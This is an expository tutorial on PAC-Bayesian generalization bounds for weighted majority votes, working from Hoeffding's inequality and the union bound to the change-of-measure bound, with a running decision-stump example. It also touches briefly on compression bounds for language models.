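# PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Weighted Votes

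## What a weighted vote is and what a bound on its error promises

A weighted vote combines many prediction rules into one. Each rule has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the combined rule outputs the label with the most total weight. Several standard machine learning methods produce weighted votes. Bagging and random forests train many rules on resampled copies of the data and combine their predictions by vote, while boosting adds weak rules one at a time and gives the better ones more weight.

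Voting helps because errors can cancel. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, considers three rules with equal weights, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the rules are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If each rule is wrong a quarter of the time, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time. But rules learned from the same data rarely make independent errors, so we can't assume this gain.

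A generalization bound is an upper limit, calculated from the data at hand, on a rule's error rate on new data. PAC-Bayesian bounds suit weighted votes because they apply to probability distributions over rules, and a set of weights is such a distribution. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability.

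PAC-Bayesian theory began with two conference papers. In *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) brought the PAC and Bayesian traditions together. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1998) proved the first bounds called PAC-Bayesian. McAllester (1999), in the journal version of that paper, described the aim as letting users build in prior knowledge about a problem and still have a guarantee that holds if that knowledge is wrong.

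### Examples, losses and voters

Suppose a teacher wants to use a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is the grade and the label y is "pass" or "fail". The sample is a list of n such pairs from last year. A hypothesis h is a fixed prediction rule, such as "predict 'pass' if the grade is above 60". A rule like this, with a single threshold, is called a decision stump.

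The theory assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution and that new examples come from the same distribution. The distribution can be unknown. If this year's exam is harder than last year's, the second assumption fails and the guarantees no longer hold. Seldin gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to handle tweets.

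A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a prediction is. Work on votes mostly uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages of it matter:

- The expected loss L(h) is the error rate of h on new data.
- The empirical loss L̂(h) is the error rate of h on the n examples of the sample, also called its training error.

The teacher can calculate L̂(h) but wants to know L(h). The teacher spreads the weights over a set of M rules, called the hypothesis class. A rule h that takes part in a vote is called a voter, and ρ(h) is its weight.

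### The vote and the randomized classifier

The same weights define two predictors. The weighted vote adds up the weights of the voters that choose each label and outputs the label with the largest total. The randomized classifier, known as the Gibbs classifier, draws one voter at random according to the weights for each prediction and outputs that voter's label.

For example, three stumps might have thresholds of 55, 70 and 60 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a student with a grade of 64, the first and third predict a pass and the second predicts a fail.

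| | Weighted vote | Randomized classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "pass", every time | "pass" with probability 0.7, "fail" with probability 0.3 |
| Chance of an error if the student passes | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an error if the student fails | 1 | 0.7 |

Two runs of the randomized classifier on this student give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is awkward in medical diagnosis, for example, where a patient needs a single answer that a second run would reproduce (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026, *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*).

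For a student with a grade of 57, only the first stump predicts a pass, so each label has a weight of exactly 0.5. Seldin lets the user break such ties in any way. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, count a tie as an error, which simplifies the analysis. This is also cautious, because an upper bound on the error rate with ties counted as errors holds however ties are broken.

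One quantity connects the two predictors. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, define it as the total weight of the voters that are wrong on a given example:

W(x, y) = sum of ρ(h) over all voters h with h(x) ≠ y.

The error weight W is the total weight of the voters that are wrong. For the student with a grade of 64, W is 0.3 if the student passes and 0.7 if not. With two labels, the vote errs exactly when W is at least one half. With three or more labels, W can reach one half without an error. For example, if the voter with weight 0.5 is right and the other two choose different wrong labels, the right label wins with weight 0.5 against 0.3 and 0.2. So with three or more labels, the probability that W ≥ 1/2 is an upper bound on the vote's error rate.

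The randomized classifier errs on an example with probability W, so its expected loss is the mean of W over new examples. This mean equals the weighted average of the voters' expected losses, the sum of ρ(h)L(h), because the order of averaging over examples and voters doesn't matter.

The mean of W and the probability that W reaches one half can differ greatly. Germain and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which W is just below one half on every example. If W is always 0.49, the randomized classifier is wrong 49% of the time and the vote is never wrong. The vote can also do worse than the randomized classifier. If W is 0.5 on 40% of examples and 0 on the rest, the randomized classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the vote is wrong 40% of the time.

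Users mostly want the vote, but the randomized classifier is much easier to analyse. Its expected loss is the weighted average of the voters' losses, so it can be computed from each voter's loss and weight. The vote's error rate also depends on which voters make mistakes on the same examples.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

Under a typical guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the expected loss is at most B, a number the user calculates from the sample. The guarantee may fail with probability at most δ, the confidence parameter. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of a certificate that an error rate is at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99.

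The probability is over the draw of the sample. For a fixed rule, L(h) is a fixed but unknown number, while L̂(h) and B vary with the sample. Seldin warns that the usual notation, L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε, hides this. It means that the random quantity L̂(h) is no more than ε below L(h), but it looks like a claim about where L(h) falls.

Suppose 1,000 teams each collect their own sample and calculate a bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them get a false bound, and those teams cannot tell from their data that it is false. For any one team, the statement "this vote errs at most 12% of the time" is either true or false, and it should not be read as a 95% degree of belief about that vote. Such a belief would require a probability distribution over possible data sources, which PAC-Bayesian theory does not use. Seldin classes the theory as frequentist despite its name.

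When the weights depend on the sample, each team ends up with a different vote, and each vote has its own fixed expected loss. PAC-Bayesian bounds handle this by holding for every possible set of weights at once, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample. A team can therefore look at its data before choosing its weights.

A bound also gives only an upper limit on the error rate, so a vote with a bound of 0.12 may have a true error rate of 0.03. Alquier notes that such a bound does not show whether more data would lower the figure. Some bounds are vacuous, meaning that they give only what was already known without data, such as that the error rate is at most 1.

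### Why the training error of a chosen rule is too low

If we choose a rule h before seeing the sample, its training error equals L(h) on average, because each of its n losses has mean L(h). This is no longer true if we use the sample to choose h.

Seldin uses a problem with no pattern to show how badly a rule can overfit. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. The hypothesis class contains all 2^(2n) rules that assign "odd" or "even" to each student number. The sample is n random draws from the students, with repeats possible. Some rule in the class fits the sample perfectly, so the training error of the chosen rule is zero. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and on those the rule does no better on average than a coin toss. Its expected loss is therefore at least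 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Because of repeats, when n is large, about 61% of the students are missing from the sample and the expected loss is close to 0.30.

Seldin proves that more data does not guarantee a small gap between expected and empirical loss if, for every n, a class can produce every labelling of some set of 2n points. For such a class and any sample size n, there are problems on which the largest gap averages at least 0.25.

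Smaller classes have the same bias in a milder form. Take M = 100 decision stumps, fixed in advance, a sample of n = 2,000 examples, and δ = 0.05. Under equal weights the average training error is 0.25, or 500 mistakes per stump. The best stump has a training error of 0.20, or 400 mistakes. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

The best stump's lead could be partly luck. Suppose all 100 stumps had an expected loss of 0.25 and erred independently. Their training errors would then scatter around 0.25 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,000), or about 0.0097. The lowest of the 100 would typically be about two and a half standard deviations below 0.25, near 0.226. So choosing the stump with the lowest training error alone could make it look more than two percentage points better than it is.

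The observed 0.20 is well below 0.226, so the best stump probably has a real advantage. Even so, when we pick the stump with the lowest training error, that error underestimates its expected loss on average. The lowest training error is on average no higher than the lowest expected loss in the class, and no chosen rule can have an expected loss below that. Shifting weight towards stumps with low training errors is a softer kind of selection and has a similar effect.

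Examples that played no part in the choice would give an unbiased estimate, but setting them aside leaves fewer to learn from. Seldin adds that calling some data a "test set" does not help if anyone then uses it to choose between methods. Generalization bounds instead use all the data and add a penalty for selection. The simplest penalty, which comes from the union bound, depends on the number of voters, while the PAC-Bayesian penalty depends on how far the weights have moved.

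### How far the weights have moved

Movement is measured from the prior π, a distribution over the class that the user fixes without looking at the sample used to compute the bound. The posterior ρ is the distribution used as the vote's weights, and it may depend on the sample in any way. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but ρ need not come from Bayes' rule, and nobody has to believe that π is correct.

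The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far ρ is from π:

KL(ρ‖π) = sum over h of ρ(h) ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ).

For the three voters with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a prior of 1/3 each, this gives

0.5 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.6 = 0.203 − 0.032 − 0.102 = 0.069.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if ρ gives weight to a voter to which π gives none. It is also not symmetric. If π weights three voters equally and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence of ρ from π is ln 3, or about 1.10, while the divergence of π from ρ is infinite.

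A lower-case kl denotes the same divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Seldin shows that n tosses of a coin with bias p give a share q of heads with probability at most exp(−n kl(q‖p)). The same bound applies to the mistakes of a single stump with an expected loss of 0.25. If it makes exactly 400 mistakes on 2,000 examples, its error rate is 0.20. The divergence kl(0.20‖0.25) is 0.0070, so the probability of this result is at most exp(−14), less than one in a million.

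When the prior gives every voter the weight 1/M, the larger divergence takes a simple form. The ratio ρ(h)/π(h) becomes Mρ(h), the logarithm splits into two parts, and the result is

KL(ρ‖uniform) = ln M − H(ρ), where H(ρ) = −(sum over h of ρ(h) ln ρ(h)).

H(ρ) is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. For the three voters it is 1.030, and ln 3 − 1.030 again gives 0.069.

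Entropy is easier to picture after exponentiation. If k voters share the weight equally, then H(ρ) = ln k and exp(H) = k. For uneven weights, exp(H) works as an effective number of voters. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an effective number of 2.8, slightly below the actual three. The divergence from equal weights is then the logarithm of M divided by the effective number. For the 100 stumps:

| Weights | Entropy H(ρ) | Effective number exp(H) | KL(ρ‖uniform) |
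|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 | 4.61 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal on 50 | 3.91 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Half on one, the rest spread evenly | 2.99 | 19.9 | 1.61 |
| Equal on 10 | 2.30 | 10 | 2.30 |
| All on one | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

If two stumps have the same training error, splitting the weight equally between them instead of putting it all on one lowers the divergence by ln 2 without changing the average training error.

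Going from equal weights to the best stump alone cuts the average training error from 0.25 to 0.20, with a divergence of 4.61. Putting half the weight on the best stump and spreading the rest evenly cuts the error to about 0.225, which is half the improvement with roughly a third of the divergence.

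## Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over a class of voters

The best of the 100 stumps has a training error of 0.20, and part of its lead may be luck. To bound its expected loss, we need to know how far a training error can fall below the expected loss by chance. This is easiest to work out for a single rule chosen without using the sample.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the losses of a fixed rule h on the n examples. They are independent, they lie between 0 and 1, their mean is L(h), and their average on the sample is L̂(h). An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that the average falls short of the mean by ε or more:

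P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²), for every ε > 0.

The same bound applies to the probability that the average is too high by ε or more. The proof below follows Seldin, with the losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Write Dᵢ = L(h) − Zᵢ. Each Dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The training error is too low by at least ε exactly when the Dᵢ add up to at least nε. For any λ > 0, this is the same as

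exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ≥ exp(λnε).

The exponential turns the sum into a product, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. So the mean of the left-hand side, called an exponential moment, splits into n factors of the form E[exp(λDᵢ)]. This step requires independence. If the sample were one student copied n times, L̂(h) would be 0 or 1 for every n, and no such inequality could hold.

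Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor:

E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

To prove it, let the interval for D run from −p to 1 − p. The exponential function is convex, so between these two points it lies on or below the straight line that joins its values there:

exp(λD) ≤ (D + p) exp(λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p − D) exp(−λp).

Now take the mean of both sides. Since D has mean zero, it drops out on the right, which leaves

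p exp(λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p) exp(−λp) = exp(φ(λ)), where φ(λ) = −λp + ln(1 − p + p exp(λ)).

At λ = 0, both φ and its first derivative are zero. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p exp(λ) / (1 − p + p exp(λ)), and q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, φ(λ) is at most (λ²/2) × (1/4) = λ²/8, which proves the lemma. The product of the n factors is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8).

Markov's inequality turns this limit on a mean into a limit on a probability. If a quantity is never negative and has mean m, it reaches the level a with probability at most m/a, because otherwise its mean would be larger than m. With a = exp(λnε), this gives

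P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε).

This holds for every λ > 0, so we can choose the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. The exponent is quadratic in λ and reaches its minimum of −2nε² at λ = 4ε, which completes the proof. Seldin points out that the best λ does not depend on the sample, so we can fix it before any data arrive.

The inequality is loose because its proof bounds q(1 − q), the variance of a coin with bias q, by 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. This is pessimistic for a rule that is rarely wrong, because its loss varies less than a fair coin toss. For a stump with an expected loss of 0.25, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a training error of 0.20 or less by exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. The divergence kl gave a smaller bound of exp(−14) for exactly 400 mistakes.

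### One fixed rule

To get a guarantee with confidence parameter δ, set exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The square root is the slack of the bound. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.027, and halving it takes four times as many examples. The slack grows slowly as δ shrinks, reaching only 0.044 when δ is a hundred times smaller.

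If the teacher had chosen one stump before seeing the sample, and that stump had a training error of 0.20, the teacher could report a bound of 0.227. The same calculation is wrong if the teacher chose the stump because it had the lowest training error of the 100.

For any one stump, the probability that its training error is more than 0.027 below its expected loss is at most 0.05, but the samples on which this happens differ from stump to stump. If all 100 stumps had an expected loss of 0.25 and erred independently, the stump with the lowest training error would have an error more than 0.027 too low on about 20% of samples, four times the 5% allowed for a single stump.

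The proof fails at the split into n factors because the choice of stump depends on all n examples. The selected stump's losses are therefore no longer independent draws with mean L(h).

### The union bound

Alquier avoids this problem by noting that the gap between expected and empirical loss for the chosen rule is at most the largest gap in the class. If all M gaps are small at once, the chosen rule's gap is small, whichever rule the user picks and however they pick it.

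The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Give each of the M rules a failure probability of δ/M. By the bound for one fixed rule, each then needs a slack of √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), and the M failure probabilities add up to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M rules at once,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

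In the running example, the slack rises from 0.027 to 0.044. The bound for the best stump is 0.20 + 0.044 = 0.244, which holds even though the teacher used the sample to find that stump.

To show that one stump is better than another, we need an upper bound on the first stump's expected loss and a lower bound on the second's. Using both sides of Hoeffding's inequality for all 100 stumps replaces M by 2M and raises the slack to about 0.046. The best stump's expected loss is then at most 0.246, while a stump with a training error of 0.25 could have an expected loss as low as 0.204. The guarantee shows that the best stump has a lower expected loss only when the other stump's training error is above about 0.291.

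Finite classes are common even when the original set of possible rules is infinite. Seldin's main example is validation, in which a user trains M candidate models on one part of the data and compares them on another. The user is then choosing among M fixed rules, so the bound applies with n equal to the size of the second part.

### Why the size of the class enters as a logarithm

The failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially as 2nε² grows, so making it M times smaller only requires adding ln M to 2nε².

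Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker because it uses only the variance, would not give this. It limits the failure probability for one rule to 1/(4nε²). For a single stump, the slack is 0.05, not much worse than the 0.027 from Hoeffding's inequality. But after a union bound over 100 stumps, the slack becomes √(M/(4nδ)) = 0.5, more than ten times the 0.044 from Hoeffding's inequality.

In one of Seldin's exercises, a hospital runs a competition to find a classifier for a disease, and each team submits one. With probability at least 95%, the winner's measured error must not be more than 0.05 below its expected loss. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of teams, the number it allows grows exponentially with the number of patients kept for the evaluation. With 1,000 patients, the bound allows 0.05 × exp(5), or 7 teams. With 2,000, it allows 0.05 × exp(10), or about 1,100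 teams.

The logarithm does not help if M grows exponentially with n. As Alquier notes, the bound is useful only when ln M is small compared with n. In the birthday problem, the class contains 2^(2n) rules, so the slack is at least √(ln 2), or 0.83, for every n. Prompts, the instructions given to a language model, are a more practical case. There are V^ℓ possible prompts of length ℓ over a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that this number can make such bounds vacuous on small samples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of length 20, ln M is about 216, so the slack is about 0.23 with 2,000 examples and above 1 with 100.

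Near-duplicates also make the bound unnecessarily loose. Suppose all grades are whole numbers, and the 100 stumps form 10 groups of 10, where the thresholds within each group lie between the same two whole numbers, such as 60.1 and 60.2. The stumps in a group give the same predictions, so a sample that makes the error of one look too low does the same for all ten, but the union bound adds the probability of this event ten times. Counting each group once reduces the slack from 0.044 to 0.036. When stumps are similar but not identical, their unlucky samples overlap only partly, and the bound ignores this overlap because it depends only on the count M. Seldin remarks that the "richness" of the class matters here, rather than the number of rules.

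### From single rules to weights

So far the bound concerns single rules, but it takes only one line to bring in weights. When the M inequalities all hold, we can multiply each by ρ(h) and add them up:

sum of ρ(h)L(h) ≤ sum of ρ(h)L̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

The slack doesn't change, because the weights add up to 1. The weights may also depend on the sample in any way. All the probability is in the statement that the M inequalities hold together. After that, taking an average is arithmetic, and it can't add to the failure probability. For three ways of weighting the stumps, the bound gives:

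| Weights | Average training error | Bound on the average expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 | 0.250 | 0.294 |
| Half on the best, the rest spread evenly | 0.225 | 0.269 |
| All on the best | 0.200 | 0.244 |

The slack is 0.044 in every row. This is larger than necessary in the first row, where the teacher has not used the sample to choose anything. If the teacher commits to equal weights in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the n values of the error weight W, whose mean is the average expected loss. The slack is then 0.027, which gives a bound of 0.277 instead of 0.294. In a better bound, the slack would grow gradually from the smaller value to the larger one as the weights move away from equal.

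Because the slack is constant, this bound is also always lowest when all the weight is on the stump with the lowest training error, so minimizing it never favors a vote over that stump alone.

The bound is on the expected loss of the randomized classifier. The vote's error rate can be up to twice as large.

### The voters and the votes over them

In the finite-class bound, M is the number of voters, so the bound does not cover a weighted vote whose weights were tuned on the sample. A vote is a fixed rule once its weights are known, but a user who tunes them is choosing from a larger class, with infinitely many possible sets of weights.

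Published work uses "hypothesis" for members of either class. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) starts from a finite set of base classifiers and defines the hypothesis space as the set of votes over them. It considers several kinds of probability distribution over these votes. A draw from a categorical distribution puts all the weight on one base classifier, so it is a single voter, while a draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a full set of weights and therefore a vote.

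The union bound is useless over infinitely many sets of weights if each has the same positive failure probability, but many sets of weights give the same predictions. With three voters and two labels, there are only four different weighted votes, apart from ties. If one voter has more than half the weight, its label always wins. Otherwise, the label that at least two voters choose wins.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory on this kind of counting. Their argument adds an imaginary second sample of n examples. If a rule's training error is far below its expected loss, it is probably also well below the rule's error rate on the second sample, so it is enough to compare the rule's error rates on the two samples. Even an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns of labels on 2n examples, so a union bound over these patterns replaces the union bound over rules.

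The number of patterns depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. On 2n examples, with 2n at least d, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (2en/d)^d patterns, where e is 2.718…. A standard form of the resulting bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

L ≤ L̂ + √( ( d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

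For votes over M fixed voters and two labels, the VC dimension d is at most M. With labels +1 and −1, the voters' predictions on an example form a point in M-dimensional space, and the vote outputs the sign of a weighted sum of that point's coordinates. The vote is therefore a linear separator through the origin, and the class of all such separators in M dimensions has VC dimension M.

With M = 100, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 0.49. This bound applies to the vote itself, but a vote with a training error of 0.15 would have a bound of 0.64, which is worse than guessing between two labels. (Seldin proves a version with larger constants, which would give a slack of about 1.8 here.) Reducing the slack to 0.044 would require about 540,000 examples.

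The problem is the number of free weights, not that the class is infinite. The class of all rules of the form "predict 'pass' if the grade is above t" is also infinite, but its VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can fail the higher of two grades and pass the lower. The same formula gives this class a slack of 0.083, about twice the slack for 100 stumps fixed in advance, and the bound covers every possible threshold.

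### Sharing the failure probability unequally

The union bound only needs the failure probabilities to add up to at most δ. They don't have to be equal. Before seeing the sample, the user can choose shares π(h) that add up to at most 1 and give rule h the failure probability π(h)δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h at once,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln( 1/(π(h)δ) ) / (2n) ).

This is the Occam's razor bound, named for the usual practice of giving larger shares to simpler rules. If every share is 1/M, it becomes the finite-class bound. The shares act as the prior, and they must not depend on the sample because Hoeffding's inequality applies only when the failure probability is fixed in advance. Poorly chosen shares loosen the bound for the rules that perform well, but the bound remains valid.

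Suppose the teacher expects a threshold of 60 to work best and gives that stump half of the total, with the other half spread evenly over the remaining 99. The slack for that stump falls from 0.044 to 0.030, while the slack for each of the others rises only to 0.046. A strong preference that turns out to be wrong therefore loosens the bound only slightly, again because of the logarithm.

Unequal shares also make infinite classes possible, as long as we can list the rules one by one. Seldin's example is the class of binary decision trees of any depth. Suppose a tree of depth d asks d yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. It has 2^d leaves, and each leaf carries one of two labels, so there are 2^(2^d) such trees. Give depth d a share of 1/2^(d+1) in total, which adds up to 1 over d = 0, 1, 2, …, and divide it equally among the trees of that depth. Then

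ln(1/π(h)) = (2^d + d + 1) ln 2.

With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the slack depends on the depth as follows:

| Depth | Leaves | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.424 |

The bound can guide the choice of depth. Going from depth 4 to depth 6 lowers the bound only if the training error falls by more than 0.048. Almost all of the slack at larger depths comes from the number of leaves, so dividing the total between depths differently, for example with shares of 1/((d+1)(d+2)), changes the bound little.

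Real trees also differ in the question used at each branching point. With k possible questions, this adds (2^d − 1) ln k to the logarithm. For depth d = 4 and k = 10, the slack rises from 0.066 to 0.114.

The same bound applies to large language models through compression. If each model has a code in bits, and no code is the beginning of another, then the shares π(h) = 2^(−code length) add up to at most 1, and ln(1/π(h)) is the code length times ln 2. The bound can then be informative even for a model with billions of parameters, if the model's code is short compared with its training data. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) report the tightest bounds so far for models of this size. They train a student model on text that it generates itself, while a teacher model selects which samples to use, and the code records only the selections. For models trained on 20 tokens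 per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, so ln(1/π(h)) is about 0.035 per training token. The previous best bounds, from 2025, used parameters rounded to 4 bits, which gives about 0.14 per training token. The new bound, a variant for token-by-token prediction, also tightens as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. This bound covers the student, not the teacher. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead replaces the model with a surrogate that uses P concepts from a pool of m. The logarithm of the class size is then at most P ln(em/P), and extra terms account for the mismatch between surrogate and model.

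### Averaging the weighted bound

The Occam's razor bound also holds for all rules at once, so we can average it under any weights ρ. This time the slack differs from rule to rule, and the average contains a weighted sum of square roots. The square root is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average:

sum of ρ(h)L(h) ≤ sum of ρ(h)L̂(h) + √( ( sum of ρ(h) ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

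The sum inside the square root splits into two familiar quantities. By definition, KL(ρ‖π) is the sum of ρ(h) ln(1/π(h)) minus the entropy H(ρ). The slack is therefore

√( ( KL(ρ‖π) + H(ρ) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

The divergence from the prior now appears in the bound, but the entropy H(ρ) cancels its benefit. If the prior gives the 100 stumps equal shares, the divergence and the entropy add up to ln 100 for every choice of weights, so the slack is again 0.044. Without the entropy, the slack for equal weights would fall to 0.027, the value for a single fixed rule. The PAC-Bayesian bound removes the entropy and adds a small term that grows with the logarithm of n.

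## Replacing class size with a distribution over voters

The averaged union bound first limits the gap between expected loss and training error for every voter, then takes the weighted average. Limiting the average doesn't require limiting every gap. When the weights are spread over many stumps, one stump with an unusually low training error barely changes the average, yet the union bound still allots part of the failure probability to each stump. The PAC-Bayesian proof averages earlier. It uses the prior to combine all the voters' gaps into a single random number, limits that number once, and then derives a bound that holds for every possible set of weights.

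E_ρ f denotes the weighted average of f, the sum of ρ(h)f(h) over all voters, and E_π f is the same average under the prior. So E_ρ L is the expected loss of the randomized classifier, and E_ρ L̂ is the weighted average of the voters' training errors.

### The change-of-measure inequality

The step from the prior to the posterior uses an inequality that has nothing to do with samples. For any bounded function f on the voters and any distributions ρ and π,

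E_ρ f ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(f).

Alquier credits the finite case to Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. To prove it, define a distribution that shifts the prior towards voters with a large f:

π_f(h) = π(h) exp(f(h)) / E_π exp(f).

The divergence of ρ from π_f is the average under ρ of ln(ρ(h)/π_f(h)). Substituting the definition of π_f gives

KL(ρ‖π_f) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ f + ln E_π exp(f).

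A divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when ρ = π_f.

The inequality holds for the three voters with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a prior of 1/3 each, and an f that is 1 for the first voter and 0 for the others. The left side, E_ρ f, is 0.5. The right side is 0.522, the sum of the divergence (0.069) and ln((e + 1 + 1)/3) (0.453).

If ρ puts all its weight on one voter h, the inequality becomes f(h) ≤ ln(1/π(h)) + ln E_π exp(f). This holds because π(h) exp(f(h)) is one of the nonnegative terms in the sum E_π exp(f). So if E_π exp(f) is small, no voter with a substantial prior weight can have a large f.

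### The bound for a fixed λ

Let λ > 0 be a number chosen before seeing the sample, and let f(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)). E_S is the mean over the draw of the sample. The proof has five steps.

1. **Hoeffding's lemma for each voter.** The gap L(h) − L̂(h) is the average of n independent terms, so exp(f(h)) is a product of n independent factors. By Hoeffding's lemma, each has a mean of at most exp(λ²/(8n²)). So E_S exp(f(h)) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)) for every voter. (Here λ multiplies an average instead of a sum, which makes it n times the λ in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.)
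2. **Averaging under the prior.** The limit is the same for every voter, so it also holds for the average: E_π E_S exp(f) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).
3. **Exchanging the two averages.** Since π is the same for every sample, the order doesn't matter, and E_S E_π exp(f) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).
4. **Markov's inequality.** E_π exp(f) is now a single random number that is never negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.
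5. **Change of measure.** Whenever that holds, every ρ satisfies λ(E_ρ L − E_ρ L̂) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

Dividing by λ gives the basic PAC-Bayesian bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L̂ + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier takes this version from work by the statistician Olivier Catoni. The proof uses probability only when applying Markov's inequality to a quantity that does not depend on ρ. As Seldin emphasizes, the change of measure then relates every posterior to that quantity without adding any chance of failure, so no union bound over voters or weights is needed.

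The exchange of averages fails if π depends on the sample. Suppose the teacher used the sample to find the best stump and then put all of the "prior" weight on it. The divergence would be zero, and with a suitable λ the bound would be 0.227, which is valid only for a stump chosen in advance. A prior based on separate data avoids this problem.

Suppose the teacher fixes λ = 349 for the 100 stumps, with n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and a uniform prior. This value, √(8n ln(M/δ)), gives the lowest bound for a single stump.

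| Weights | Average training error | KL(ρ‖π) | PAC-Bayesian bound | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Half on the best, the rest spread evenly | 0.225 | 1.61 | 0.260 | 0.269 |
| All on the best | 0.200 | 4.61 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The slack now grows from 0.030 to 0.044 as the weights move away from the prior. In this example the best stump alone still has the lowest bound, because its training error is lower by more than the extra slack. But minimizing the bound can now favor spreading the weights. Dividing the weight equally among ten stumps, instead of putting it all on the best one, reduces the slack by ln(10)/349, or 0.0066, so the bound falls if the ten have an average training error less than 0.0066 above that of the best.

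### Choosing λ

For given weights, the last two terms of the bound are smallest at

λ = √( 8n( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) ),

where they add up to √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This is the slack for one fixed rule with the divergence added, and it would be an ideal result. But the weights depend on the sample, so this λ does too, and the proof needs a λ that does not.

Calculating the bound for many values of λ and reporting the lowest result is the same mistake as applying the bound for one fixed stump to the best of 100 stumps. For each λ, the samples on which the bound fails have total probability at most δ, but these sets can differ between values of λ, and their union may have probability well above δ.

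The best λ is sometimes known in advance. Under a uniform prior over M voters, for example, putting all the weight on one voter gives a divergence of ln M, whichever voter it is. Alquier shows that choosing λ for this divergence recovers the finite-class union bound exactly.

A moderately wrong λ also increases the slack only slightly. If λ is r times the best value, the slack is (r + 1/r)/2 times its minimum, so doubling or halving the best λ raises the slack by only 25%. For the 100 stumps, the best λ ranges from 219 for equal weights to 349 for a single stump. Fixing λ at 349 gives a slack of 0.030 for equal weights, compared with a minimum of 0.027.

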